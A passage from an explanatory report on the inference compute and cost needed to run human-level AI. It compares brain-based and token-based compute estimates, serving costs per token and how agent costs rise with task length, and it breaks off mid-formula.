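# Inference compute and when human-level AI becomes affordable

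## What an affordability estimate has to answer

Training an AI system takes computation once, while using it (inference) takes more computation for every task. Inference is therefore a recurring expense, like a wage. For a human-level AI, meaning one that can do the work of a competent worker in most remote jobs, the computation needed for inference determines whether employers would want it in place of people and how many copies the world's chips could run. An affordability estimate tries to quantify that computation and its cost, and to work out from them when such a system could come into wide use.

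### Training, inference and their units

During training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts the text better. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Inference is the use of the finished model. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared training to putting a person through school and university, and inference to the hours that person then spends working. Epoch AI, a research group that follows computing trends, estimates that a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), while one running instance of the model uses a few dozen. A developer with 30,000 GPUs and a model that needs 30 could therefore run 1,000 instances as soon as training ends.

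The training cost also spreads over all later use. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training cost per task is a dollar after a billion tasks and a cent after 100 billion. The running cost per task doesn't fall in this way, because each task needs its own compute.

Researchers measure computation, or compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A single chip working at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 3,200 years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand such chips would take 39 days if they never had to wait for data, but in practice they do. Quantities in this field often differ by several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

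Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word long, and providers charge by the token. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A 3,000-word memo is about 4,000 tokens, so writing it costs 16 cents.

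That sum assumes that the model starts writing the memo immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Its developer trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The customer pays for the reasoning as well as the answer, so if the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before the same memo, the bill rises from 16 cents to $4.16.

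Test-time compute is the inference compute used to improve one answer, whether by longer reasoning, repeated attempts or search. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) documents an early case in detail. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent with 6 samples per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a puzzle. The larger setting used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which Ord likened to the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica. ARC Prize estimated the dollar figures afterwards from the list price of a related model. It had also paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve puzzles of this kind.

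### Three dates

A forecast that gives a single year for human-level AI may be for any of three dates. The arrival date is when somebody can first run such a system, at any price. The affordability date is when its cost per unit of accepted work falls below the human wage for the same work. The capacity date is when there is enough hardware to run it widely. A convenient unit of capacity is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI operation that yields as much accepted work as one full-time person.

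The gap between these dates depends heavily on the running cost at arrival. In an illustration for 80,000 Hours, Ord compared a system that does human-level work for 10 cents an hour with one that costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would try to put the first into all kinds of jobs at once, while the second might change very little at first. In the expensive case, he argued, the technology would affect society at the pace its price fell, and the end of the training run would matter much less. If the wage is $50 an hour, the $10,000 price has to fall by a factor of 200 to match it. The affordability date then comes about 2.3 years after arrival if the price drops tenfold a year, or 4.8 years after if it drops threefold.

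The ARC puzzles are a small example of this sequence. In December 2024 an AI system scored 87.5 per cent at about 900 times what a person charged. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a July 2026 model that scored 89.0 per cent on the same kind of unpublished set at 2 cents a puzzle. AI became cheaper than a person at some point in those nineteen months. The example illustrates the gap between AI being able to do a task and being cheaper than a person at it, but it is poor evidence of how long that gap would be for human-level AI, because puzzles with short, checkable answers are very different from a whole job.

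The supply of chips limits how much work AI can do, separately from what the work costs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a developer who matches the performance of a bigger training run by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task. On the day the model is ready, the available chips can then take on only 1 per cent as many tasks as they could with the model from the bigger training run. If employers want more AI labour than the chips can supply, the chips' owners can charge nearly as much as a human wage, even where running the chips costs far less. It therefore seems better to define the affordability date by operating cost rather than price, and to count capacity separately.

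Human-level AI could become affordable soon after it first appears. If it came from a larger training run and were cheap to run, the training chips could be used to run it immediately, and Ord expects that the owner could put the profits into more chips. If it were expensive to run at first, researchers would have time to study such systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they had much effect on the economy.

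### The affordability condition

An employer with a task to get done is comparing two costs. Let H be the cost of having a person do it, C the cost of one attempt by the AI, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and K the cost of checking per result that the employer finally accepts. The AI is affordable for that task when

C/p + K < H

The division by p accounts for failed attempts. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of succeeding, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so at $3 an attempt and a one-in-four chance, a success costs $12 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed this quotient as a measure of language models and compared it with the cost of hiring an expert. If p is zero, the quotient is infinite, and no price cut will help. Assuming independence is generous, because a model that has failed a problem once may well fail it again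 for the same reason. An average success rate over a mixed batch of tasks can also hide some that the model will never solve.

Extra test-time compute raises C and, usually, p, so whether it is worth the money depends on the task. For the o3 preview, moving from 6 samples to 1,024 solved more puzzles but raised the cost per solved puzzle from about $34 to about $5,200, which would be worthwhile only if the solutions were very valuable. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer when the user takes either the model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper for the problem. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was about 400 times as expensive as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 against $15.33 for the small model.

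Checking is the easiest term to underestimate, because a reviewer has to read the failures as well as the successes. If one review costs R and every attempt gets one, then K is R/p. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from real professional work, provides figures for all the terms. On 220 tasks, the expert cost $361 on average and a review $86. Graders preferred GPT-5's deliverable to the expert's 39 per cent of the time. An attempt by the model cost about 76 cents, which makes it 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody reviews the result. With review, and repeated attempts until one is good enough, an accepted deliverable costs around $2 in model fees and $220 in reviewers' time, so the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.63. (Counting only one review per accepted result would wrongly give $88 and a fourfold saving.) The older GPT-4o was cheaper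 to run, at about 7 cents an attempt, but graders preferred its work only 12.5 per cent of the time, so by the same calculation its accepted deliverables cost nearly twice as much as the expert's.

These models are now old, and the calculation puts them at a disadvantage in some ways. It counts a model's work as acceptable only if graders prefer it to an expert's, which is a strict test. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged them usable but weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the time normally spent reviewing the human's work. But they also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which favors the models.

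Better models raise p, but they do not by themselves remove the cost of review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) points out that GDPval's experts took 404 minutes to do a task and its reviewers took 109 minutes to check it. As long as a person reviews every output at that pace, even an instant and flawless model could make the work at most 3.7 times faster. K should also cover the errors that reviewers miss. In one of Lijo's examples, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling quickly with more compute, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to scarce experts and slow feedback. It predicts that many employers will respond by deploying unverified work. A projection based on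 token prices alone will therefore put affordability too early wherever people still have to check the output. It should be more accurate for work such as programming, where automatic tests can do part of the checking.

H, p and K vary between tasks, so the condition will hold for some tasks years before others. The date when human-level AI becomes affordable is best understood as the date when the condition holds for most of the work in most remote jobs.

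### How running cost became the question

Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI from 2020 on mainly estimated how much compute training would need and when a developer could afford it. They treated running costs as small, which was reasonable at the time. Progress came from larger training runs, whose compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Ord cites. A model that got its ability in training might well cost much less to run than a person costs to employ.

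Two developments in late 2024 unsettled that picture. Press reports said that the leading companies were getting disappointing gains from models much larger than GPT-4, though people disagreed about how disappointing the gains were. And in September OpenAI announced o1, with two charts showing that its score on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. The o3 results followed in December. Developers and customers could now, within limits, buy better performance when they used a model, so how to trade training compute against inference compute became a practical decision. For forecasts, Ord concluded that each order of magnitude of improvement that comes from inference at deployment may raise the cost of using the system by up to an order of magnitude, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people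 they could replace.

Running cost has remained a matter of choice since then, though more reasoning effort does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a newer test, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent for $48,090 over the whole test. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098, because it finished the games in fewer moves. With different software that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, the same model reached 99.9 per cent for under $19,000. Costs can differ just as much between models of similar ability. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), two OpenAI models one point apart on the firm's index of general ability cost $0.72 and $3.26 per task. A level of ability therefore has no single running cost, and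 a forecast has to specify the model, the effort setting and the surrounding software.

A forecaster who wants all three dates starts by estimating the compute that one worker-equivalent needs, with estimates of the brain's computation as one rough guide. The forecaster then converts that compute into a cost per finished task and asks how much of the cost a developer could avoid by training for longer. The next step is to estimate the price when human-level AI arrives and how fast it will fall, partly through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one. Finally, the forecaster counts the copies that the available hardware can run and judges how quickly their work would change the economy.

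## Estimating the compute needed to run one human-equivalent AI

Forecasters have estimated the compute needed to run a human-level AI in two ways. Some estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the human brain. Others start from existing language models and multiply the compute per token by the number of tokens that an hour of work takes. For an hour of office work, the brain-based method gives about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. The token-based method, with a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-5, gives between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP. Most of the difference comes from the model size each method assumes.

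### Starting from the brain

The most detailed brain-based estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He sets out the arithmetic in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

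Carlsmith puts most weight on his "mechanistic method", which counts the signals passing between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Each neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the brain's synapses together carry 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of a spike at a synapse, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling what makes each neuron fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed for learning plausibly fits within that range too. He expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add little, because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

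These ranges depend on a judgement about how much biological detail matters, and neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. Scaling one neural-network model of a single neuron up to the whole brain would give about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one separately may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

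The functional method starts with a brain function that a computer can roughly match, then scales that computer's compute up to the whole brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then supposes that fully human performance would need 100 times as much, and that this kind of recognition uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls both of these inputs "very made-up". Estimates based on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending mainly on how much computation the retina is assumed to do.

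The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Under this principle, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower, though this figure is not a strict ceiling because the brain may work through operations quite unlike FLOP. The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, infers computing power from how much information the brain moves around. He reports two estimates that he had not checked, one of 10^14 FLOP/s or less and the other of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

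Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer. He also warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

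In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She centred her estimate of the compute needed to run a system that somebody might actually train on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. For reading, that amount is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report. Running a model at a thousand times human speed, on a thousand times the hardware, therefore takes the same compute per subjective second as running it at human speed.

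Cotra explained the factor of ten in an interview with Filan (2021). A transformative model could be somewhat less capable and less general than a person, which might save one order of magnitude. But engineers' designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolution's, as with cameras and eyes, so the net adjustment is one order of magnitude upwards. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Rohin Shah argues that some adjustment is necessary because the brain's FLOP/s stay the same while algorithms improve. A forecaster who used them unadjusted would have estimated the same compute requirement in 1980 as in 2020. Shah describes the size of the adjustment as an intuitive guess, and Cotra widened her uncertainty considerably when she made it. Her estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s applies to the model designs of 2020, which she expected to keep improving.

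Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's anchors fit AI progress since 2020 well. That judgement rests partly on a subjective sense of how far AI still has to go, which is too imprecise to confirm a factor of ten in running compute.

Steven Byrnes starts from the same evidence but reaches a lower estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 per cent probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent probability that a gaming PC of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. His standard for ability is high: the AI must be able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But he also assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that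 time making it more efficient.

Byrnes thinks that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second, and that 1 FLOP is enough for each. He then argues for cutting this estimate substantially, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify the size of the cut. Counting the FLOP needed to imitate neurons might overstate the requirement, just as a laptop needs vastly more computation to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them itself. Byrnes therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do.

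One commenter replied that the brain's connections are sparse, while graphics chips reach top speed only on dense arithmetic. The commenter added that a model with as many synapses as the brain would need about 100 of these cards just to move its data fast enough. In 2024, Byrnes raised his estimate of the information an adult brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes, but he kept both probabilities. His biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will make up for it with scale. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI at parity with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. That is 3,000 times his upper bound, although he notes that Metaculus set a much lower standard for human parity than he did.

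Byrnes allows several years for improvement, so his estimate is more useful for judging how far running costs might eventually fall than how much compute the first human-level AI will need.

### Starting from a language model

Anyone who knows the size of a language model can estimate its compute per token. To process a token, the model uses each of its weights, or parameters, in roughly one multiplication and one addition. So

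FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The word "active" is needed because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. In this design, called mixture of experts, a small component routes each token to a few specialised blocks of the network.

AI companies rarely publish the active parameter counts of their leading models. In an October 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. This outside estimate spans a factor of six, and OpenAI has since released models whose sizes may be quite different.

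The number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work is harder to estimate. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a blog post, gives a very low figure of 3,600, citing an estimate that people consciously perceive only 10 bits a second, or about one token. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), Boaz Barak started from speech. People talk at about 150 words a minute, which he took to be 200 tokens, or roughly 10,000 an hour. He raised this to between 100,000 and 1 million tokens an hour to allow for unspoken thought and for the 10 to 100 attempts a model might need before one was reliable enough to use.

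Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens correspond to a person's work. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 30,000 tokens an hour, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that times people on tasks and tests whether AI can do them. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

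The METR figure deserves the most weight for software work because it is the only one based on observing a model do the job. It happens to match Barak's range, which he guessed before reasoning models existed. The other figures describe how fast people speak, think or perceive, and there is no strong reason to expect a model to need the same number of tokens.

The estimate also depends on which tokens are counted. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools, and it usually receives the history of the task again at each step. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen. Providers normally cache the intermediate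 results for such text, so the model doesn't have to repeat the main calculation. Each token should therefore count once, when the model first reads or writes it. Applying the formula to every token an agent is billed for could overstate the compute several times over.

Reading and writing take about the same number of FLOP per token, but a chip can read many tokens at once, while it has to write them one after another. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* therefore models reading and writing separately when estimating how many tokens the world's chips can produce.

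### What a long context adds

Cached text still requires compute. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes each new token using all the earlier tokens in its context, which is the text currently available to the model. This step is called attention, and the formula above leaves out the compute it requires.

One can estimate the extra compute from the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. In every layer of the network, the model compares the new token with each earlier one and then blends in what it has stored about that earlier token. Each operation takes about 2 × width FLOP, so attention costs 4 × width for every token in the context. A standard layer has about 12 × width² parameters, which cost 24 × width² FLOP per token. Dividing the first cost by the second gives

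attention compute / parameter compute ≈ context length / (6 × width)

A model with 125 layers and a width of 10,000, for example, has about 150 billion parameters. With 10,000 tokens in its context, attention adds about 17 per cent to the compute for each new token. Attention doubles the compute at 60,000 tokens and multiplies it by six at 300,000.

Since the extra compute per token grows in proportion to the context, the attention compute for a whole text grows with the square of its length. Barak considered this a serious obstacle to replacing workers. Employers want workers who remember yesterday, last week and last year, but GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had a context of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. He also noted that several alternative designs aimed to make attention compute grow roughly in proportion to length. The ratio above applies to ordinary transformers,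 and a model with a more efficient form of attention would need less compute.

### One hour of office work

Suppose an analyst spends an hour reading 7,500 words of reports and writing a 750-word memo. Cotra gives typical speeds of about four words a second for reading and slightly more than one for typing. At those speeds the reading takes 31 minutes and the typing about 12, which leaves 17 minutes for thinking.

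The brain-based estimates multiply FLOP/s by 3,600 seconds. For the token-based estimates, the analyst reads and writes about 11,000 tokens, but a model would also have to reason about that text, so the table also includes estimates based on human thinking speed and on GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks. The token-based estimates assume 150 billion active parameters, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. This gives 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, excluding the compute used for attention.

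| Basis of the estimate | Rate or quantity | FLOP for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Cotra's central figure | 10^16 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^19 |
| Text read and written only | 11,000 tokens | 3.3 × 10^15 |
| Human thinking speed | 30,000 tokens | 9 × 10^15 |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 100,000 tokens | 3 × 10^16 |
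| GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 1,000,000 tokens | 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith's figure is 400 times the estimate from human thinking speed, but only 12 times the highest token estimate. Attention could narrow the gap further. It would add about a quarter to the total if the model kept all 30,000 tokens in one context. With a million tokens in context, the total would rise more than ninefold, to 2.8 × 10^18, close to Carlsmith's figure. In practice, agents often summarise or drop old text to limit this extra compute.

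The rest of the gap comes mainly from model size. Cotra estimated that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and 2,000 times the 150 billion in the table. With a model that size, 30,000 tokens would take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, half of what her brain-based figure gives for the hour. The two methods therefore agree quite well if they assume the same model size.

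The main disagreement is over whether a human-level AI has to be close to the size of the brain. In 2022, Barak guessed that a system able to replace many remote workers would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters. With his range of tokens per hour, the formula gives 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's figure. Three years later, GPT-5 could do some software tasks that take people an hour. Epoch AI estimates that it has at most a thirtieth as many active parameters as the low end of Barak's guess. This is good evidence that some skilled work doesn't require a brain-sized model, but weaker evidence about a whole job, which also involves remembering earlier work, learning on the job and recovering from mistakes.

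### Epoch AI's factor of 500

The same difference appears in the Epoch AI essay that supplied the GPT-5 figures, which estimates how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could run. Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 10^25 FLOP a day for inference and that GPT-5 could process about 19 trillion tokens a day. This would be enough for 80 million workers at human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million at GPT-5's token use on METR tasks. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a very wide margin of error. Dividing the 10^25 FLOP by the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s instead gave about 100,000 workers, which the essay describes as around 500 times fewer.

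The factor of 500 doesn't follow from the essay's published numbers. The median of 7 million is 70 times the brain-based count, and the estimate of 80 million based on thinking speed is 800 times that count.

Working hours account for a factor of three in either case, because the brain-based count includes compute for 24 hours a day per worker and the token-based count includes only eight. If both use eight hours, the brain-based count rises to about 350,000 workers. The gap then shrinks to a factor of about 20 for the combined estimate and 230 for the one based on thinking speed.

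The remaining gap comes from compute per working hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 8 tokens a second. At the 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token used in the table, a model running at that rate needs 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 1/400 of Carlsmith's figure. Epoch AI's count gives a smaller gap, a factor of 230, because 19 trillion tokens from 10^25 FLOP is about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, near the top of its range. GPT-5's heavier token use on the METR tasks brings the combined estimate closer to the brain-based one.

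Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers covers only the tasks that GPT-5 can already do, whereas Carlsmith was looking for a compute budget large enough for any cognitive task a person can perform. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is 20 or 230 times as efficient as a brain. If human-level AI needs a model ten times the size of GPT-5, or ten times as many tokens per hour of work, the number of workers falls by a factor of ten.

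### What the first system will use

The brain-based figures are a poor guide to how much compute the first human-level AI will need, because they are enough only with the right software. Carlsmith did not try to estimate how hard that software would be to create. The first system could need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s if its developers rely on brute force, as Byrnes fears. It could also need far less, as the work GPT-5 can already do suggests. The brain-based figures are still useful as a rough check on high forecasts. A forecast of 10^22 FLOP/s, for example, is above nearly all of Carlsmith's estimates and should have a specific reason behind it. The figures can't rule out low forecasts in the same way, because human-level AI may need less compute than the brain uses.

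Token-based estimates describe real systems, but the number of tokens per hour varies enormously with the task. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, while METR's software tasks take many more. Work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop programs may take even more compute. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary on such tasks, and each step took longer as the work went on. It also reports that the best agent succeeded about as often as people did, so a success rate alone can hide a large difference in compute.

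The amount of reasoning can matter even more than the task. At its most expensive setting, the o3 preview used 57 million tokens on a single ARC puzzle. If each token took 3 × 10^11 FLOP, the puzzle would take 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which the brain would need nearly five hours to perform at Carlsmith's estimated rate. A model much smaller than the brain can therefore use more compute than brain-based estimates predict if it needs enough reasoning or enough attempts.

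The choice of model makes a comparable difference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

A reasonable range for a human-level AI whose design is unknown seems to be 10^16 to 4 × 10^19 FLOP per hour of work. The low end assumes a model about the size of GPT-5 that needs no more tokens than a person thinking, and the high end is Cotra's estimate. The range already spans more than three orders of magnitude, and both ends could be wrong. For a particular system, a forecaster can make a much better estimate by running it on a representative sample of the work, at a fixed level of reasoning effort, and counting the tokens it uses per completed task.

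## Turning runtime compute into a cost per completed task

The same arithmetic on the same chips can cost a hundred times as much in one setting as in another. Chips running a language model often spend more time fetching data than calculating, and the balance depends on how many users they serve at once and how much text each user has stored. Employers also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. An estimate in FLOP therefore needs converting first into a cost per token and then into a cost per completed task.

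### How chips serve a model

Serving a request has two stages. The chips first process the prompt, thousands of tokens at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then generate the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory again for each token.

A hypothetical server has eight chips that together perform 10^16 FLOP/s, hold 1.5 terabytes in memory and read 50 terabytes per second from it. It runs a model with 150 billion parameters, all active and each stored in one byte. When the server handles a single user, reading the parameters takes 3 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, so the chips are calculating only 1 per cent of the time.

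Providers avoid most of this waste by batching, which means writing the next token for many users at once. With 100 users in the batch, the server still fetches the weights only once, and it can do the 3 milliseconds of arithmetic during the fetch. It writes 100 times as many tokens in about the same time.

Long contexts limit batching. In every layer, attention uses two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. The server stores them in a key-value cache. All users share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache, which the server must read whenever it generates a token for that user. A standard transformer with 125 layers and a width of 10,000 stores 2.5 million numbers per token. Many newer designs store far fewer, so suppose the invented model stores a tenth as many, or 0.25 megabytes per token at one byte per number.

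Agents build up very large caches. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. On the invented server, a session of that length needs about 36 gigabytes of cache, so only 38 sessions fit beside the weights. To write one token for each of them, the server has to fetch nearly everything in its memory, which takes 30 milliseconds.

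### From chip-hours to token prices

The cost of writing a token is

cost per token = server cost per hour / (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its full-load output that the server actually delivers. Quiet hours, faults and spare capacity for busy periods all reduce it. If the invented server costs $24 an hour, or $3 per chip, and always runs at full load, the formula gives these costs:

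| Users in the batch | Text stored per user | Tokens written per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | 333 | $20.00 |
| 100 | Very little | 33,300 | $0.20 |
| 38 | 142,000 tokens | 1,270 | $5.26 |

At 50 per cent utilisation, all three costs double. The hourly figure is also uncertain, partly because nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. A $40,000 chip costs 91 cents an hour over five years but 65 cents over seven, excluding power, networking and buildings.

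For agents, reading input can cost more than writing output, even though most of the input is cached. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that caches supply more than 95 per cent of agents' input, which leaves about 7,000 new tokens to read in a request of 142,000. On the hypothetical server, reading them takes about 0.7 seconds and writing the 444 output tokens uses 0.35 seconds of the server's time, so the request costs 0.7 cents. Without the cache, it would cost over 6 cents.

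A provider can also sell speed. Smaller batches give each user faster answers but spread the cost of fetching the weights over fewer tokens. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges twice as much to run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed.

FLOP/s are a poor measure of how much serving a chip can do. Epoch AI has built an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that, by this measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

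Customers pay the list price, which includes the provider's margin. The essay *Ways to think about token pricing* cites widespread reports that inference has gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent. If so, tokens that sell for $40 per million cost about $20 to $24 to produce, including the servers but not the training of the next model. The essay argues that the price can settle anywhere between the seller's marginal cost and what the work is worth to the buyer, and that a supply shortage makes today's prices unstable. A margin of this size has little effect on a forecast of when human-level AI becomes affordable, though. If running costs fall tenfold a year, a factor of two in cost moves the date by less than four months.

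The number of tokens a model uses matters more than its list prices. Fable 5.2 has the same list prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, but O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable used 275 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. It averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task.

### How agent costs rise with task length

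In December 2025, Ord asked whether the costs of AI agents were rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks they could do. METR measures that length as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the time horizon and the cost per task both triple in a year, AI stays equally expensive relative to a person. If the cost rises faster than the time horizon, the best agents become more expensive relative to people even as they become more capable.

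Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps adding compute until performance stops improving, and sometimes goes far beyond that point. He instead used a chart, published with METR's GPT-5 results, that plots each model's time horizon against the amount spent per task. He divided the cost by the time horizon to get a cost per hour of work, measured by how long the work would take a person.

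Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. At that point, o3 cost $40 an hour, and xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost much more near the limit of their abilities, with Grok 4 rising to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

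These are costs per attempt, and a model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. GPT-5's two-hour task cost $240 per attempt, so each success cost about $480, twice what the engineer would charge. For o3, each success on a 90-minute task cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. But the correlation was weak, the chart covered few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. He also suspected that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. Such an error would move a model's whole curve without changing its shape, so the steep rise along GPT-5's curve is better evidence than the comparison between companies. That rise implies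 that extrapolating METR's time horizons predicts when AI will be able to do a task, but not when using it for that task will be affordable.

### The half-life model

Ord had earlier proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. If a task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, the agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute of work that the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

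p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length in human working time and h is the half-life, which equals METR's 50 per cent time horizon. Under this model, an agent with a two-hour half-life is 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 39 minutes, and 99 per cent reliable only on those of less than two minutes.

If an attempt costs c dollars per human hour, then

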